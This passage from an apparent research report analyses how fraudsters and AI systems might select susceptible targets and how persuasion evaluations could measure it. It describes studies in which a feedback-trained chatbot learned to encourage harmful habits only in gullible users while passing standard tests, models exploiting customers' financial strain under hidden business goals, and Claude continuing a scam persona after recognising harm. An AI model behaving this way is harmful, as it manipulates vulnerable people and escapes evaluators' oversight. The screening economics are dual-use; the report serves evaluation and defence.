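The cost analysis assumes that phishers can't observe people's traits before choosing targets. Human experts who could screen targets would earn more than estimated, which would narrow their gap with AI. The analysis also omits the time needed to turn a click into money, which Heiding and colleagues acknowledge probably makes their profit estimates too high.

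### What could make screening valuable again?

Automated profiling could make the screening score more accurate. If it raised the AUC from 0.9 to 0.99, then at $0.50 a failure the fraudster would pursue 77,000 people instead of 301,000, and the lift would rise from 3 to about 13. The average would again be a poor guide to success per contact, but the number of victims would rise only 7%, from 901 to 968. At $50 a failure, the number of victims would rise from 105 to 676. Better scores therefore add the most victims while conversation is still expensive.

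Profiling also has to be worth what it costs. Heiding and colleagues spent about four cents on computing to research each person and write the email. At that price, scoring a million people would cost $40,000. The original score would be worth this if each failure cost $0.50, but not if each cost $0.05.

An accurate profile may not produce a good score, either. The AI tool found correct and sufficient information about 88% of its targets, but the researchers didn't test whether that information predicted who would click or pay.

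Greater persuasive skill makes screening less important because it raises the density of viable targets. If density doubles and the score works equally well on the new targets, the number of victims rises from 901 to about 1,906 when each failure costs $0.50. When each failure costs $50, it rises from 105 to about 385, nearly fourfold. A doubling of the average success rate in an evaluation would therefore roughly match the increase in victims when conversation is cheap, but badly understate it when conversation is expensive.

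Account bans can keep failures expensive even when AI conversation is cheap. Suppose one in 20 failed targets reports the fraudster, who then loses accounts worth $90. This adds $4.50 to the average cost of a failure, raising it from $0.50 to $5. The number of victims falls from 901 to 507, and the lift rises from 3 to about 14. Bans can happen on a large scale. *How global scammers use U.S. tech to fleece people* (2026) reports that American authorities and technology companies disrupted more than 1.4 million accounts linked to Southeast Asian scam networks in four days in May 2026.

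A strict limit on the number of contacts would restore the full value of screening, however little each conversation cost. If bans stopped a fraudster after 1,200 contacts, choosing people at random would yield about one victim, while choosing the highest scorers would yield 105.

The effect of automatic detection depends on when it happens. In tests by Heiding and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised about 97% of phishing emails. It raised no false alarms, but the test included only 18 legitimate emails, so its false-alarm rate could be as high as 18%. If a filter caught 97% of frauds at the first message, the fraudster in the $0.50 example would still find about 25 victims. If it caught them only after the fraudster had paid for the conversation, the most profitable strategy would find about 7, and the lift would rise to 40. Filters may work much less well on long conversations, such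 as the romance-baiting dialogues that Gressel and colleagues tested.

Fraudsters also have to move the money, and McKenzie notes that banks employ large teams to block illegal transfers. If moving the money used up half of each profit, the number of victims would fall only from 901 to 818, because a success would still be worth 1,000 times the cost of a failure. Reversing half of the payments would reduce the number more, to about 409, because Herley doesn't count a target as viable if the fraudster can't keep the money, so the density of viable targets would halve.

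If a fraudster could move money from only a few victims, choosing targets would matter again, even if conversation were free. The best targets would be the people with the most to lose, who may not be the most susceptible.

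## Can an AI system learn to pick out susceptible people?

In the screening model, the fraudster supplies the score that ranks people. An AI system might instead learn such a score itself, through training that rewards it whenever a user responds well. Williams and colleagues were the first to demonstrate this directly, in 2024, using simulated users. No published study seems to have repeated the demonstration with real users.

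### Training a chatbot on users' approval

Companies can train a chatbot on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Williams and colleagues imitated this process with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, safety-trained model from Meta. In the experiment on targeting, the chatbot acted as a therapist for simulated users struggling with problems such as gambling, smoking, theft or violence. Each user sent one message, the chatbot replied once, and a second language model rated the reply from 1 to 10 as that user would. The researchers then trained the chatbot to imitate the highest-rated sixteenth of its replies and avoid the lowest-rated sixteenth, and repeated the cycle many times.

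Some users were "gameable", meaning they gave high ratings to replies that encouraged their harmful habit. When every user was gameable, the chatbot learned within a few cycles to encourage these habits. One trained chatbot praised a pharmacist's plan to take medicines from work and sell them to pay for lottery tickets.

In the next experiment, only 2% of users were gameable, and the rest preferred sound advice. A chatbot that encouraged everyone would get poor ratings from most users, while one that encouraged nobody would miss the high ratings from the 2%. To get the most approval, the chatbot had to tell the two groups apart, and it learned to do so. The effect showed little sign of weakening as gameable users became rarer.

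### How the chatbot recognised them

Each user came with a short profile of their age, job, history and character traits, like the notes some chatbots keep from earlier conversations. The traits implied that gameable users were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, and that the others were independent. When two users differed only in these traits, the trained chatbot encouraged the gameable one and advised the other properly.

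The word "gullible" nearly reveals which users are gameable, so Williams and colleagues repeated the experiment with four other kinds of cue. Half of the users in these repeats were gameable.

| What distinguished gameable users | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|
| Clear hints in the opening message, with no profile | Targeted them, and learned faster than with the original profiles |
| Faint hints in the opening message, with no profile | Struggled after one message, but succeeded after two |
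| Nothing at the start, only what they wrote later | Behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with others |
| Favourite colour, red or blue | Targeted people who liked red, and learned faster than with the original profiles |

The colour result shows that the chatbot could target users by a detail that correlated with high ratings for harmful replies, without understanding gullibility. Deleting personality traits from users' profiles might therefore not prevent targeting, because other details could stand in for them.

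In the third check, the chatbot made many mistakes. If its judgements of users followed bell curves, harmful behaviour rates of 75% with gameable users and 20% with others would correspond to an AUC of about 0.86, better than any score that researchers have built from the traits of real fraud victims. But half of the users were gameable, which made the population easy to screen. At the same error rates, if only 2% of users were gameable, 93% of the harmful conversations would be with people who didn't reward the harmful behaviour. Williams and colleagues expect the rates to change with the share of gameable users, since a chatbot that is unsure about someone does better to assume they are the more common type.

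None of the four checks included gullible users who were both rare and not described as gullible in their profiles. The 2% result therefore shows that a chatbot can learn to target a small minority whose profiles describe them as gullible, but not that it could find the same people from faint hints.

### Why standard tests missed it

Williams and colleagues gave the trained chatbots three public tests. Two measure sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). In one, the model answers 1,070 quiz questions, sometimes after the user suggests an answer. In the other, it comments on 210 arguments, poems and mathematical solutions, sometimes after the user claims to like or dislike the work. The third measures toxic language in the model's completions of 400 unfinished sentences.

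These tests don't trigger the behaviour because they include nothing resembling a trusting person who wants permission to keep gambling. Even chatbots trained entirely on gameable users often scored about the same as the original model. When only 2% of the users were gameable, there was no difference.

More realistic conversations would help, but not if the test sampled users at random and reported an average. If 2% of users were gameable, a chatbot that harmed all of them and nobody else would have an average harm rate of only 2%.

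Another language model could usually recognise the harmful therapy replies when given them, but using it as a check requires conversations like those in training, which outside evaluators rarely have. Adding standard safety data, up to three quarters of the training total, improved the chatbot's test scores but did not stop it from encouraging harmful habits.

### From simulated users to real ones

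Llama-3-8B is very small by current standards. Williams and colleagues also found that Google's Gemma 2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, learned harmful behaviour from user feedback, but those models are old and small too. A more capable model might recognise susceptible users from subtler cues, or its safety training might be harder to undo.

Profiles in the simulation also predicted behaviour much more reliably than real people's profiles do. The researchers first decided whether a user was gameable, then had one language model write a matching profile and instructed another to give matching ratings.

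Winning a user's approval is also different from persuading them. The simulated therapy users already wanted to gamble or steal, and the chatbot learned which of them would welcome encouragement. It didn't have to learn whose mind it could change, which a fraudster or propagandist would need to know.

Developers train models on feedback from real users, and *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) describes how companies repeatedly retrain them on new batches of it. The paper found that a small number of malicious ratings could plant false information in a model, which changed its replies to all users, not just vulnerable ones. When the ratings come from paid raters, the model usually has no information about each rater, so it can learn to exploit weaknesses that most raters share but not those of one individual. A chatbot that remembers its users can learn to exploit individual weaknesses too.

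There is some evidence from real people, but it doesn't show that models learn to pick out susceptible users. Wen and colleagues (2024), cited by Williams and colleagues, found that training on human approval taught models to mislead human evaluators about factual and coding questions. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined conversations that real users of Anthropic's Claude had rated, looking for signs that the AI was weakening people's own judgement or control. These signs were most common in conversations about mental health and personal relationships. But people who rate conversations may differ from those who don't, and people may bring their most difficult problems to these conversations regardless of how the AI behaves.

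### Inferring traits from text

To pick out susceptible people deliberately, an AI system has to learn something about them, use it to predict who will be persuaded, and treat those people differently. The evidence is strongest for the first ability. Language models have inferred depression, stress and suicidal thoughts from what people write, and have found wording associated with isolation and hopelessness, according to *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026).

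Language models estimate personality with modest accuracy. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) cites a study by Peters and Matz in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 estimated people's personality traits from their Facebook posts. The estimates correlated at 0.29 to 0.33 with people's own questionnaire answers. Piastra and Catellani found correlations of about 0.25 to 0.40 using other written text, and the model's stated confidence poorly predicted whether it was right. These studies used models now several generations old.

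A trait predicts susceptibility imperfectly, and errors in estimating the trait make the prediction worse. Suppose a trait correlates at 0.3 with the effect of a persuasion attempt, and a model's estimate of the trait correlates at 0.33 with the true trait. If the model's errors are unrelated to susceptibility, its estimate will correlate at only about 0.1 with the effect. In the earlier bell-curve example, targeting the 1% of people with the highest estimates would raise the average effect from 3 points to only 4.1, compared with 6.2 using the true trait.

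A model can also seem accurate without being able to rank people. *Seeing Is Not Knowing* (2026), a paper on mental health and young people's social media conversations, separates three questions about such inferences: whether they match what people report about themselves, whether they preserve the differences between people, and whether the text contains enough evidence for them. Screening depends mostly on the second. A model that rated everyone as slightly lonely could be nearly right about most people but would be useless for choosing among them.

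### Predicting who will comply

No published study seems to have asked a language model to predict which people would comply with a request and then checked the predictions against what those people did. The nearest work predicts which messages succeed, which could help a persuader write a better message but not choose a better target. *A Hybrid Theory and Data-driven Approach to Persuasion Detection* (2025) used a language model to rate arguments from Change My View, an online forum where people invite others to change their minds, on qualities such as how interesting they were. A statistical model then used the ratings to predict which arguments had persuaded someone.

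Inferring people's traits can't substitute for this missing evidence, because even accurately measured traits often fail to predict compliance. Loneliness did not significantly predict who went along with the fake government agency in the Chicago experiment, so a model that detected loneliness perfectly would have been little help in picking out those people. Conventional machine learning did only slightly better than chance at predicting which Chinese households would lose money to fraud.

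A language model might still do better than these studies suggest. It could use details that no questionnaire covers, such as how someone responds to a small request, and Williams and colleagues' chatbot did better after a second message. It could also learn directly from results, as that chatbot did, without first estimating any recognised trait. But it would need feedback from many people who had complied, and it would be short of that data, as a new fraudster is.

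### Acting on what a customer reveals

Many newer models will use a person's vulnerability against them if a business gives them a reason to. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, tested 15 models as customer-service assistants in 540 everyday situations where a customer had to choose between two options. The researchers first recorded which option the model recommended by default, then instructed it to get the customer to take the other. In one example, an airline customer who was short of money asked whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. The assistant recommended the refund every time until the researchers told it to promote the voucher. It then gave the customer's lack of money as a reason to take the voucher.

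Each vulnerable customer's message included one sentence about their circumstances, such as "Money is extremely tight for me right now," and a matched message included the opposite, such as "Money is not an issue for me right now." The researchers measured how often replies used the customer's circumstances as a reason or pressure to take the promoted option. They then calculated how much the hidden goal raised this rate for vulnerable customers and subtracted the rise for matched customers.

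Among the nine open models, the hidden goal raised exploitation by 6.7 percentage points more for anxious customers than for calm ones, and by 10.4 percentage points more for customers short of money than for those with plenty. The differences grew to 11.6 and 15.8 percentage points when the instructions also offered the model points for success and told it to consider what the customer believed, wanted and feared. But the models used a customer's lack of knowledge less often than they used the matched customer's knowledge, and having nobody to talk to made no difference.

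Twelve of the 15 models exploited distress or financial strain in this way. Newer models were not consistently better or worse. The newest Gemini model tested had differences of 19.4 points for distress and 21.6 for financial strain. GPT-4.1-mini also exploited vulnerable customers, but GPT-5.4-mini used money worries less than the matched customers' wealth. GPT-6.1 Sol promoted the business's option in at most 2.1% of replies, so developers can evidently train a model not to do this.

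The researchers call the behaviour targeting, but most of it is what this report calls tailoring, because the business wanted every customer to take the promoted option and the measure compares the arguments in the replies, not how often the model left a customer alone. The chatbot trained by Williams and colleagues, by contrast, behaved harmfully with some users and properly with others. The business's customers also stated their vulnerability, so the models didn't have to infer it.

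Jiang and colleagues used simulated customers, so they didn't test whether real people would follow the advice. They cite an experiment by Sabour and colleagues (2026) in which GPT-4o advised real people while pursuing a hidden objective. The odds that people chose the worse option rose five- to eightfold, yet they still rated the adviser as helpful. This shows that an AI adviser with a hidden objective can influence real choices, but it doesn't show that an AI system can predict which people will be influenced.

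An outsider can often detect exploitation from the conversation alone. In balanced test sets, where half of the promotional replies were exploitative, detectors trained on examples classified 83% of replies correctly when they could see both the customer's message and the reply. For open models, they missed 15% to 29% of exploitative replies to vulnerable customers, compared with 8% to 16% of those to matched customers. Even a perfect detector that reads one conversation at a time couldn't show whether a model picks out susceptible people, because that requires comparing how the model treats different people.

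### Tests in which an agent chooses whom to approach

No published test from 2026 appears to let an AI agent choose whom to persuade. The closest ones fix the target in advance. In *Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026), for example, a language model plays a fraudster and can change tactics when it meets resistance, such as moving from urgency to emotional pressure. But the researchers give it an identity to impersonate, a plan of attack and another AI agent as its target.

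The best evidence about how agents choose targets when left to decide for themselves is still AISI's hacking test, in which an agent picked out a software maintainer. But one incident can't show how often agents would select people or how well they would do it. We don't yet know whether an agent with a list of people and a persuasive goal would look for the most susceptible.

### Selection by advertising systems

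Advertising systems already select people for fraudsters, without anyone intending it. They learn from users' reactions, much as Williams and colleagues' chatbot did, and show people more of what they respond to. Reuters reported in November 2025, citing internal Meta documents, that people who click on scam advertisements on Meta's platforms are likely to see more of them, because the company's system personalises advertisements to users' interests. The article is reprinted on the Pulitzer Prizes' page *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*.

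A click can work as a screening score. Suppose 1% of people are viable targets for a scam, and 20% of them click on its advertisement, compared with 1% of everyone else. Then about 17% of those who click are viable, which is 17 times the base rate (a lift of 17). These numbers are invented, and real clicks may be much less informative, since people also click by accident or out of curiosity. If the advertising system then shows those people advertisements for other scams, each new fraudster benefits from the earlier clicks without having collected any data.

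Even a weak score matters at Meta's scale. A Meta document from December 2024 estimated that users saw 15 billion scam advertisements a day with clear signs of fraud. Meta told Reuters that the documents gave "a selective view", that an internal estimate of its revenue from scams and other banned advertising was too high, and that users' reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58% in 18 months. It is unclear how many more scam advertisements people see after clicking on one, or whether they lose more money.

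Meta bans advertisers only if its automated systems are at least 95% certain of fraud. It charges other suspected fraudsters more to advertise, and said scam reports declined after it introduced this policy. A decline would fit Herley's model, in which scammers find fewer people worth pursuing when each attempt costs more.

Fraudsters also pay for targeting openly. OpenAI concluded in *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) that targeted social media advertisements seem to have been a key driver of engagement in a dating scam. Sophia (2026) reports in *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* that a dating scam aimed at Indonesian men used ChatGPT to write promotional text and advertisements for a fake dating service, and probably defrauded hundreds of people a month. In schemes like these, a language model can write the message while an advertising system selects who sees it.

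### Reports of criminals profiling victims

AI developers have found criminals using models to analyse potential victims, but have not shown that the analysis identifies susceptible people. Anthropic (2025) described someone who used Claude to turn stolen records of people's computer use into profiles of their behaviour and interests. The company saw this as a move towards "behavioral profiling and victim prioritization". The profiles also covered weaknesses in people's computer security, so they may have been more useful for hacking than for persuasion. Anthropic did not report whether the people ranked highest were easier to defraud.

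A year later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described another group that used Claude to profile hundreds of people in Israel and the Jewish diaspora. The group already had a list of targets, so Claude added information about these people but did not choose them.

The same report describes a network of more than 20 dating apps that passed off AI characters as real people. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 of these characters talked to at least 25,000 people and sent about 2.4 million messages, or roughly 90 per person. Users selected themselves by joining a dating app. The operators' software also tracked which users had begun to suspect they were talking to a bot, which could help the operators decide whom to keep pursuing. In a few conversations, users disclosed serious illness or distress, and Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but continued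 in character.

Other reports don't mention a model selecting targets. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) gives more detail on the Cambodian network that ran many kinds of scam at once. The network used ChatGPT to create fake identities, translate and write messages, and manage its staff, but OpenAI doesn't report that the network used it to decide whom to approach.

These reports can't show how common profiling is. Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable, and a developer sees only what people do with its own models. A fraudster could rank victims with ordinary software, or with an open model on their own computer, without any AI company knowing.

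Some fraudsters may not need to predict who is susceptible, because they can start from a list of earlier victims. Sophia also reports that several accounts used OpenAI's models to pose as law firms and approach people who had already been defrauded.

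## How can an evaluation take target selection into account?

An evaluation can take target selection into account by ranking participants before they talk to the AI, then reporting the AI's effect on the highest-ranked people as well as on everyone. Marketing and medical researchers already analyse experiments this way, but no published evaluation of AI persuasion seems to do so.

### Describing the persuader

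Evaluators first need to specify which persuader they are worried about by stating who selects the targets, from what population, with what information, and how much the persuader loses from each failed attempt. All four differ between a romance fraudster working from a purchased marketing list and a chatbot that remembers its users.

The screening score should use only what that persuader could know. If the fraudster has only names and ages, a score that includes a loneliness questionnaire will overstate the danger. A score will understate the danger if it leaves out records of past payments that the fraudster has. Researchers who are unsure what the persuader knows can build two scores and report both.

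Some persuaders judge people by their first replies. To imitate them, researchers can have every participant exchange a few neutral messages with the AI and use those messages in calculating the participant's score. They would then randomly choose who goes on to the persuasive conversation.

### The targeting curve

Suppose researchers collect this information from 20,000 people and randomly assign half of them to talk to the AI. They use the results from 10,000 participants, drawn from both groups, to build a score that predicts the AI's effect on each person. They rank the other 10,000 by that score. Among the top 10%, they subtract the control group's average outcome from the average outcome of those who talked to the AI. They repeat this for other cutoffs, such as the top 1% and the top 20%.

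Yadlowsky, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Treatment Prioritization Rules via Rank-Weighted Average Treatment Effects*, define a curve that summarises these results. For the top fraction *u* of the ranking, its height is:

TOC(*u*) = mean effect among the top fraction *u* − mean effect among everyone

The targeting operator characteristic (TOC) curve measures, at every level of selectivity, the same gap that the covariance identity describes. In the earlier bell-curve example, where the average effect was 3 points and the score had a 0.3 correlation with the effect, the curve's height is 2.1 points at the top 10% and 3.2 at the top 1%. It always falls to zero when *u* is 1, because everyone is selected.

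A flat curve rules out gains only for a persuader with similar information, because people may still differ in ways the score doesn't capture.

To reduce the curve to one number, researchers can take a weighted average of its height, which Yadlowsky and colleagues call a rank-weighted average treatment effect. Weighting every point on the curve equally gives the area under it, or AUTOC. Weighting each point by *u* gives the Qini coefficient, which is common in marketing. Both are equivalent to averaging individual effects with weights that depend on a person's place in the ranking:

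| Place in the ranking | Weight in AUTOC | Weight in Qini |
|---|---|---|
| Top 0.1% | 5.9 | 0.50 |
| Top 1% | 3.6 | 0.49 |
| Top 10% | 1.3 | 0.40 |
| Middle | −0.3 | 0 |
| Bottom | −1.0 | −0.50 |

AUTOC suits fraud better than Qini because it gives much more weight to the very top of the ranking. In simulations with 400 participants, Yadlowsky and colleagues found that AUTOC detected differences better when only a tenth of people responded at all, while Qini did better when most people responded.

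They also tried the method on advertising data from the company Criteo, where the outcome was about as rare as in fraud. In the full data, 0.31% of people assigned to see an advertisement became customers, compared with 0.19% of the control group, an average effect of 0.12 percentage points. The researchers built a score using data from 320,000 people and tested it on another 320,000. The AUTOC was 0.25 percentage points, about twice the average effect, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.15 to 0.35. The experiment was large enough to show that choosing targets would have helped this advertiser.

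Smaller experiments can easily miss such differences. In two trials of blood-pressure treatment, with 9,069 and 4,535 patients, none of five scores significantly predicted who benefited more. Earlier analyses of the same trials had reported differences in who benefited, but Yadlowsky and colleagues found problems in the methods or reporting that would tend to invalidate some of them.

### Why the score needs separate data

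If researchers build and test a score on the same people, chance differences will look like real ones. Suppose an AI moves everyone by exactly 3 points. Researchers divide 1,000 participants into 20 groups of 50 by some irrelevant trait, and half of each group talks to the AI. If other influences make opinion changes vary with a standard deviation of 15 points, each group's estimated effect has a standard error of about 4.2 points. On average, the largest of the 20 estimates will be about 11 points, an apparent lift of 3.6, even though the AI would move new participants with the same trait by only 3 points.

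In *Recursive Partitioning for Heterogeneous Causal Effects*, Athey and Imbens (2015) recommend using one sample to form the groups and another to estimate the effect in each, which they call "honest" estimation. But this leaves fewer participants for each step. According to *Generic Machine Learning Inference on Heterogenous Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments* (2017), researchers don't need to split the sample if they name a small number of groups in advance.

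An evaluation can also take the score from an earlier study. Yadlowsky and colleagues did this with the blood-pressure trials, building scores on one trial and testing them on the other. A persuasion evaluation could use a score built from fraud records or from the test of a previous model, leaving all its own participants for measuring the effect.

### How many participants would this take?

If one person in 1,000 is highly susceptible, a group needs 50,000 participants to include 50 such people on average. Two groups of that size would total 100,000 participants, more than the roughly 77,000 in the largest study of political persuasion by AI. The control group could be much smaller if the outcome, such as sending money to a stranger, almost never happens among people who haven't been approached.

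Even a study of 50,000 people gives only a rough estimate for the top of the ranking. In the earlier fraud example, a screen flagged 1% of people, and 2.5% of those flagged would pay. Among 50,000 participants, it would flag 500, of whom 12 or 13 would pay. The 95% confidence interval for the share who would pay, among those flagged, would run from about 1.3% to 4.3%.

Researchers can use fewer participants by oversampling, which means recruiting disproportionately many of the people they most need to study. Suppose they recruit 1,000 flagged and 1,000 unflagged people to talk to the AI. About 25 of the flagged people would pay, twice as many as before, with one twenty-fifth as many participants. To estimate the population average, the researchers would weight the flagged group's result at 1% and the unflagged group's at 99%, matching their shares of the population.

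Oversampling gives a good estimate for the flagged group but estimates the average poorly. The true average is 0.06%, but there is a 70% chance that none of the 1,000 unflagged people would pay, which would give an estimate of about 0.025%. If one paid, the estimate would jump to about 0.12%. Researchers who also want the average therefore need to add a large ordinary sample.

Researchers can find flagged people through two-stage recruitment, in which they give a short questionnaire to many people and invite mainly the high scorers to the experiment. If a questionnaire costs $1 and a conversation costs $15, finding 1,000 flagged people and having them talk to the AI would cost $115,000. About 50 of them would be highly susceptible. Reaching the same number of highly susceptible people through an ordinary sample would take 50,000 conversations and cost $750,000.

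Most of that saving depends on an unusually good screen, with an AUC of about 0.95. If the AUC were 0.65, closer to what researchers have achieved using people's traits, the cheapest approach would be to invite roughly the top 20%, which would still cost about $520,000.

Two-stage recruitment also loses people between stages, just as the Italian study of weekly AI conversations lost most of those who registered. If susceptible people are more likely to drop out, weighting by the original questionnaire won't fully correct the result. Researchers should assign people to groups only after they return for the second stage, so that at least the comparison between groups stays fair.

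### Can researchers extrapolate from a small test?

An alternative that requires less testing is to predict the rare cases from more common ones. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) did this for harmful requests to language models in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They measured each request's chance of getting a harmful answer, even when that chance was tiny. They then used the ten most successful requests in a small test to forecast how successful the best request would be in a much larger set.

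Their method assumes that, far enough into the tail, the logarithm of this chance shrinks toward zero by a constant factor each time the set grows tenfold. For example, suppose the best request in 100 succeeds 0.1% of the time and the best in 1,000 succeeds 1% of the time. The natural logarithms are −6.9 and −4.6, so the factor is two thirds. The next two logarithms would be −3.1 and −2.0, so the best request in 10,000 would succeed about 4.6% of the time and the best in 100,000 about 13%.

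The researchers used tests of 100 to 1,000 requests to make forecasts for sets of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the requests, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

The equivalent for a persuasion evaluation would be to forecast how likely the most susceptible person in a million is to pay. But researchers can't repeat a conversation with a person thousands of times, as they can with a request to a language model, because the person would remember the earlier conversations. They would have to estimate each person's chance of paying from a score, and a score that predicts payment poorly would miss the most susceptible people.

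The method also assumes that the small test reaches the start of the tail. In the fraud example, one person in 1,000 pays half the time and everyone else pays one time in 10,000. If a sample of 500 included none of the susceptible people, its ten most susceptible members would all have the same one-in-10,000 chance of paying. The method would then forecast that same chance for the most susceptible person in a million, which is 5,000 times too low. Extrapolation therefore requires susceptibility to rise smoothly, without a small group that is unlike everyone else.

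### Testing whether a model can rank people

The targeting curve measures what a persuader could do with a given score. A separate test could measure how well the AI can score people. Researchers would recruit people who agree to share some information, such as a profile or a few messages, and to take part in a persuasion experiment. The same persuader would make the same harmless request of everyone. The model under test would see only information collected before the request and rank people by how likely they were to comply. Comparing this ranking with who complied would give the model's AUC.

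AUC compares people who complied with people who didn't, so it doesn't depend on how common compliance is. Researchers can therefore recruit extra people who are likely to comply, without weighting. They must still choose the two groups carefully, because if most of the compliers were older people from a list of fraud victims and the rest were students, a model could get a high AUC by estimating people's ages.

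This test would need far fewer people than estimating a full targeting curve. With 500 participants, of whom 50 complied, an AUC of 0.60 would have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.51 to 0.69. With 2,000 participants and 200 compliers, the interval would be about 0.56 to 0.64. But AUC covers the whole ranking, and two scores with the same AUC can place different shares of compliers in the top 0.1%. The report should also give the share of compliers among the highest-ranked people.

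Some models may refuse to rank people by susceptibility. The evaluation should report how often this happens and calculate the AUC from the rankings the model does produce.

No published evaluation appears to do all this. The closest is *Learning to Retrieve User History and Generate User Profiles* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026), which uses posts from the debate forum Change My View. Language models predicted whether a reply had changed the poster's mind, based on the post, the reply and sometimes a profile drawn from the poster's earlier writing.

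| Model | AUC without a profile | AUC with the researchers' profile |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.64 | 0.63 |

The AUC without a profile reflects both how convincing the reply was and what the post revealed about its author. Adding a profile raised the AUC by at most 0.05, and not at all for GPT-4o mini. However, these models are old, and the people who wrote the replies varied in skill. The result also provides little evidence about people who never asked anyone to change their minds.

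An earlier study, *Can Language Models Recognize Convincing Arguments?* (2024), used votes from a debating website. Models had to predict, from a voter's traits and the text of a debate, whether the voter agreed with the proposition before reading the debate and whether they agreed afterwards. A model could do well on both predictions by guessing the voter's politics, even if it couldn't predict who would change their mind.

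Evaluators can put a model's measured AUC into Herley's screening model. Suppose one person in 100 is a viable target and a success is worth 20 times the cost of a failure. With an AUC of 0.68, the most profitable strategy reaches about 2% of viable targets, compared with 51% at an AUC of 0.9. A new model that raised the AUC from 0.68 to 0.9 would be much more dangerous to viable targets, even if it were no better at persuading them.

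### From raw results to expected victims

In a hypothetical evaluation, researchers recruit a random sample of 20,000 people and rank them with a score from an earlier study. An AI talks to half of them and then asks them to install a harmless app. The other half, the control group, gets the same request without the conversation.

| Participants | People in each group | Installed after talking to the AI | Installed in the control group | Effect, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
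|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 10,000 | 130 | 50 | 0.8 (0.5 to 1.1) |
| Top 10% | 1,000 | 27 | 8 | 1.9 (0.8 to 3.0) |
| Top 1% | 100 | 4 | 1 | 3.0 (−1.3 to 7.3) |

The lift is about 2.4 in the top 10% and 3.8 in the top 1%, although the second figure is very uncertain. Both are close to what a score with an AUC of 0.65 would produce.

The researchers then have to assume how many of the people who installed the app because of the AI would also have sent money to a fraudster. If one in eight would, the density of viable targets is 0.1%, or 1,000 in a population of a million. The next table gives the expected number of victims for a fraudster who has time for 10,000 conversations. As before, it assumes that scores follow bell curves, and that the score is as good at ranking people who would send money as it is at ranking people who install the app.

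| Screening | AUC | Victims if one in eight would pay (95% interval) | Victims if one in 80 would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 10 (7 to 13) | 1 |
| Weak | 0.65 | 37 (25 to 50) | 4 |
| Strong | 0.9 | 300 (200 to 400) | 30 |

The researchers tested only the weak score. The strong score stands for a persuader with much better information, such as records of past payments. An ordinary evaluation would give only the average effect of 0.8 points, which corresponds to the top row.

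The intervals cover only the sampling error in the average effect. The assumption about who would pay matters much more, and no harmless experiment can test it directly. But it affects every row equally, so the comparison between rows doesn't depend on it. Strong screening produces about 30 times as many victims as no screening. An evaluation could therefore be quite informative about the value of screening while leaving the number of victims very uncertain.

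The cost of a conversation determines which rows are realistic. If each victim brought in $1,000 and each failed conversation cost $5, the fraudster with strong screening would make about $250,000. The one with weak screening would lose about $13,000, and the one with none would lose about $40,000. If each failed conversation cost $0.50, all three would make money.

### Testing people without harming them

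Researchers can't take people's savings to learn who is vulnerable to fraud, so they need to test a harmless request that resembles the harmful one. A closer resemblance makes the result more informative about fraud but also increases the risk of distressing participants.

Gressel and colleagues had an AI and human partners befriend participants for a week before recommending an app. To protect participants, they excluded people in severe distress and kept every conversation platonic. Automatic alerts flagged worrying keywords, staff read the chats twice a day, and there were rules for stopping a conversation and referring the participant for help. Participants learned about the deception immediately afterwards and could have their data deleted. No one came to harm, although the study was small. Excluding people in distress was right, but it may also have removed some of those most at risk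 from a real fraudster.

Participants can't know everything in advance, because someone who expects a fake scam will be on guard. In *Phishing vulnerability compounded by older age*, adults agreed to a study of how well they "understand themselves and others" but didn't know that the researchers would send them fake phishing emails. Yu and colleagues went further with their invented government agency in Chicago, seeking no consent for the fake scam beyond participants' earlier agreement to the study of ageing. They planned to explain the scam to participants afterwards, but the pandemic disrupted this, and they were still not done when they published the results almost two years later.

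It would be better to ask people in advance whether they accept being deceived at some point, without saying when or how. They could refuse, and those who agreed would probably forget about it if enough time passed. People who agree may be more trusting than those who refuse, so the researchers should compare the two groups' scores.

Explaining the deception afterwards, known as debriefing, seems to work in ordinary studies. In *Debriefing works*, researchers showed participants the false news stories they had read earlier, said that the researchers had invented them and gave the correct facts. This successfully retracted the misinformation. In *Unringing the bell*, researchers told people about a childhood event that had never happened, and every participant still allowed the use of their data after interviewers explained the deception. Akbulut and colleagues added a compulsory quiz to check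 that participants understood the debriefing. None of this establishes that debriefing works on people who have kept paying fraudsters despite repeated warnings.

Participants may also benefit. *People Can Spot a Scam After Seeing Fakes*, from the Center for Retirement Research at Boston College, describes a study that found that seeing a watered-down scam taught people to recognise a real one.

### Working with known victims

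People who have already lost money to fraud are the most informative participants, since a random sample contains few of them. Stanford Center on Longevity's *Forewarning Reduces Fraud Susceptibility in Vulnerable Consumers* describes an experiment with people who had fallen for telephone scams. Volunteers warned some of them about fraud. Two or four weeks later, a caller told everyone that they qualified for a government grant and that a company would charge $279 to help them apply. The caller asked them only to accept a package containing information and an invoice, not to give their bank details as a real fraudster would have. People who had received a warning were less likely to accept without hesitation.

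The experiment is a useful model for designing a harmless request, but not for obtaining consent. According to *Effective forewarning requires central route processing* (Daiku, Kugihara and colleagues, 2020), the researchers selected participants without their consent, with help from the US Postal Inspection Service and a commercial company. DeLiema and colleagues approached known mail-fraud victims more respectfully, sending each household a letter that explained the survey and said that taking part was voluntary. The response rate was 23%, so enough victims would probably volunteer for a small experiment, though they may differ from those who don't reply.

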